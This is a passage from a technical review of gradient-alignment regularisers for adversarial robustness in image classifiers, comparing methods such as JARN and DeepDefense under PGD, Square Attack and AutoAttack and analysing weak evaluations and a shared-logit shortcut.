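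Alignment can also improve the results of adversarial training. Adding the diffusion targets to TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%, and clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59%. In another experiment, a larger weight on the alignment term produced more recognisable gradients and more robust networks. But the weight may also have affected the size of the gradient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gradient's pattern or its size made the networks more robust.

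Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) made a better attempt at separating them in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They rewarded cosine similarity between the correct class's gradient and a signed target, and penalised that gradient's norm. To make the target for each image, they averaged an adversarially trained network's gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image and set entries close to the mean to zero. As a control, they shuffled the pixels of every target, which destroys the pattern but keeps the values.

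The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. The second row uses a norm penalty on the gradients of all classes, without a target.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Norm penalty only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled targets from a robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
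| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

The four regularised networks had similar clean accuracy, but intact targets from a robust network gave about 17 points more accuracy at 4/255 than shuffled ones. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Shuffling more pixels made the network less robust, even though the norm of its class gradient also fell. If the norm of one class gradient is a fair measure of gradient size, a smaller gradient therefore cannot explain the advantage of the intact targets. But it may not be a fair measure, because the loss depends on differences between classes.

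Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. But shuffling the target does more than remove its interpretability. It also makes the target rough, with signs that vary irregularly between neighbours, and the network became less able to align with it. A more specific control would randomise only the signs and keep every magnitude in place. This would directly test how much of the benefit comes from the signs, but they did not run it.

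Their method needs an adversarially trained network to supply the targets, so they do not propose it as a practical defence. Their robust accuracies are also less reliable than those of Ganz and colleagues, because they come from PGD attacks alone, with three restarts.

### Claims of robustness under stronger attacks

The need for strong attacks became clear with JARN, a method from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019). JARN replaces the fixed target for the gradient with a second network, called a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish gradients from real images. The classifier learns to produce loss gradients that the discriminator mistakes for images, much as the generator in a generative adversarial network learns to produce realistic pictures.

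Raw gradients have a different range of values from images, so a small adaptor converts them first. It combines the three colour channels at each pixel, using the same weights everywhere, then applies a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The adaptor can reverse the sign of the whole gradient but not the signs of individual pixels. Alternating signs would therefore normally remain visible as noise, which the discriminator could learn to detect.

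Chan and colleagues prove that JARN's adversarial training reaches its optimum when each gradient, after conversion, reproduces the image it came from, and they use this result to connect JARN with the margin argument. But the discriminator receives one picture at a time, without the image that produced the gradient. Training therefore reaches the same optimum if the converted gradients reproduce other natural images in the right proportions, and then the margin argument does not apply.

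The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 5-step PGD | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise added to images | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Squared gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

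JARN's accuracy nearly halves when the number of PGD steps rises from 10 to 20, so 20 steps are unlikely to be enough to measure its robustness. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, and this noise alone accounts for about half of its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

Croce and Hein retrained JARN with the published code and measured 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is the network mentioned earlier that kept 71.4% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.5% under PGD with a suitable loss. Its accuracy was 2.06% under Automatic PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 58.13% under FAB. Attacks that followed its gradients for long enough therefore fooled it easily, and its reported robustness came mainly from testing it with too weak an attack.

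Chan and colleagues had tested JARN for gradient masking. They concluded that its robustness did not depend on masking, because perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained network left it with 76.7% accuracy, far above the 15.5% under direct attack. This comparison is a reasonable test for misleading gradients, but it cannot show that the direct attack stopped too early. Perturbations from a second JARN network, trained from a different starting point, reduced accuracy to 17.4%, almost as far as the direct attack, which might have raised doubts.

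JARN combined with one-step adversarial training had 46.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 45.9% for seven-step adversarial training. Croce and Hein did not test this combination.

*DeepDefense* raises similar questions. It aligns the loss gradient with the input image and does the same for the values inside the network's first few layers. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the test images that all the compared networks classified correctly. The comparison also includes a method that, according to the paper, focuses on object edges.

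| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Edge-focused alignment | Image and feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 62.44% | 74.57% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 0.12% | 42.52% | 33.79% | 57.82% |
| The same, aimed at particular classes | 0.0% | 28.04% | 15.42% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.9% | 45.13% | 57.25% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 87.7% | 86.54% |

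For both alignment methods, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy by about 17 points more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The targeted attack lowered it much further, to 19.35% for the full method, so the method's robust accuracy under these settings is at most 19.35%. Adversarial training kept 28.04% accuracy against the same attack. The paper's claim to outperform adversarial training therefore holds for most of the attacks individually, but not for the strongest one in the table.

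The AutoAttack row cannot be right if the perturbation limit was the same as for the other attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to combine four attacks, including the one aimed at particular classes, and to count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The ordinary network had 0% accuracy under the class-targeted attack alone, so it could not have had 86.34% under AutoAttack. Perhaps the researchers used a smaller limit for AutoAttack or ran it incorrectly. The paper leaves the attack settings out of its table and does not discuss the contradiction.

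The margin argument also gives this method little support. If a linear classifier without a constant term classifies an image correctly, scaling the image up raises the correct score and lowers the loss. The loss gradient then points away from the image, whereas *DeepDefense* rewards a loss gradient that points towards it.

### A function added to every class score

Signed regularisers that use class gradients have another weakness, because predictions depend only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function q(x) to every logit changes every class gradient by the gradient of q, which can be anything. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same, because the addition multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which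 cancels.

A network can use this to satisfy a signed regulariser without becoming more robust. Suppose two classes have the gradients (1, −3, 3, −1) and (−1, 3, −3, 1), both at right angles to the edge map (1, 3, 3, 1). Adding a function with the gradient 10(1, 3, 3, 1) to both logits gives

(11, 27, 33, 9) and (9, 33, 27, 11)

Each now has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the edge map, and neither has a negative entry. But the difference between them is still (2, −6, 6, −2), so an attacker can still change the difference in scores by 16ε.

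Ordinary training does not remove such a function, because the loss is the same with or without it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, where adding the same term to all the logits strongly distorted explanations based on the logits but did not change those based on the softmax probabilities.

Edge regularisation is particularly exposed to this shortcut because it uses the same target for every class, so a single shared function could align all the class gradients with the edges of each training image. Two results from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues are what we would expect if this happened to some extent. First, they could align the class gradient with the edge map, but could not do the same for the loss gradient, which a shared function cannot affect. Second, the class gradient followed the edges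 more closely than the loss gradient did in their edge-regularised Swin transformer, but not in the adversarially trained one. However, a shared function cannot explain the gain in robust accuracy, because it does not change any prediction. The edge term must also have changed the differences between classes, or something else about the network that affects those differences.

Separate targets for each class make the shortcut harder, but how much harder depends on the targets. When the targets are based on class averages, each one is r − x, where r is the average image of the class and x is the current image. If the class averages are similar, all the targets point roughly from x towards the mean of those averages, m. Adding −c‖x − m‖²/2 to every logit then gives each class gradient a component c(m − x), which nearly matches every target.

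Diffusion targets leave less room for this. Ganz and colleagues take the direction that makes an image more probable for a given class and subtract the direction that makes it more probable as an image of any kind. By Bayes' rule, the result is the gradient of the log class probability. Because the class probabilities always total 1, these gradients sum to zero when each is weighted by the probability of its class, so no single direction can have a positive cosine similarity with all the targets. In practice this holds only approximately, since the diffusion model estimates the directions from slightly noisy images. This may partly explain why diffusion targets gave about twice the robust accuracy of class averages against L∞ attacks, although the two kinds of target also differ in other ways.

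JARN and *DeepDefense* use the loss gradient, so a network can't satisfy them by adding the same function to every class score. For regularisers that use class gradients, measuring the alignment of the *differences* between those gradients tests for this shortcut. In the example above, each class gradient has a similarity of 0.995 to the edge map, but their difference has a similarity of zero.

The added function also affects how people interpret gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that class gradients look structured because the logits implicitly model how probable an image is, as well as which class it belongs to. Explanations are commonly tested by removing pixels and recording the change in a logit, but they warn that this measures the implicit model rather than the classifier's decision. They recommend recording the change in class probability or accuracy instead.

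### Size, imperfect alignment and nearby inputs

Cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's size, even when the signs are kept. Noack and colleagues addressed this by adding a norm penalty. JARN's adaptor makes the problem worse because it can rescale a tiny or huge gradient to the range of an image.

A gradient could match its target well and still let an L∞ attacker do most of the first-order damage through small entries with alternating signs. If a gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.74 to its target, 45% of its squared length lies in other directions. Suppose the target is spread evenly over 5% of the colour values and the rest of the gradient is spread evenly over the whole image. The absolute values of that remainder then add up to about four times as much as those of the aligned part, because many small entries have a much larger L1 norm than a few large ones with the same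 squared length. Even with a similarity of 0.96, the remainder would still add up to about 1.3 times as much.

Finally, like a gradient-norm penalty, a signed regulariser acts only at the training images. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000t) to the loss, where t is the distance moved in some direction, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. A network could use such ripples to point the gradient in the right direction at each training image while barely changing the loss over the distance an attacker can move. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that two networks can have nearly the same losses but very different loss gradients. The ripples would not necessarily mask the gradients, since PGD with ordinary step sizes could step over them.

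Ganz and colleagues found that the alignment in their networks extended well beyond the training images. When they changed test images by following the class gradients over long distances, recognisable features of the chosen class appeared, which would be unlikely if the alignment came from local ripples. In *DeepDefense*, by contrast, the similarity between the loss gradient and the image was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images, even before any attack.
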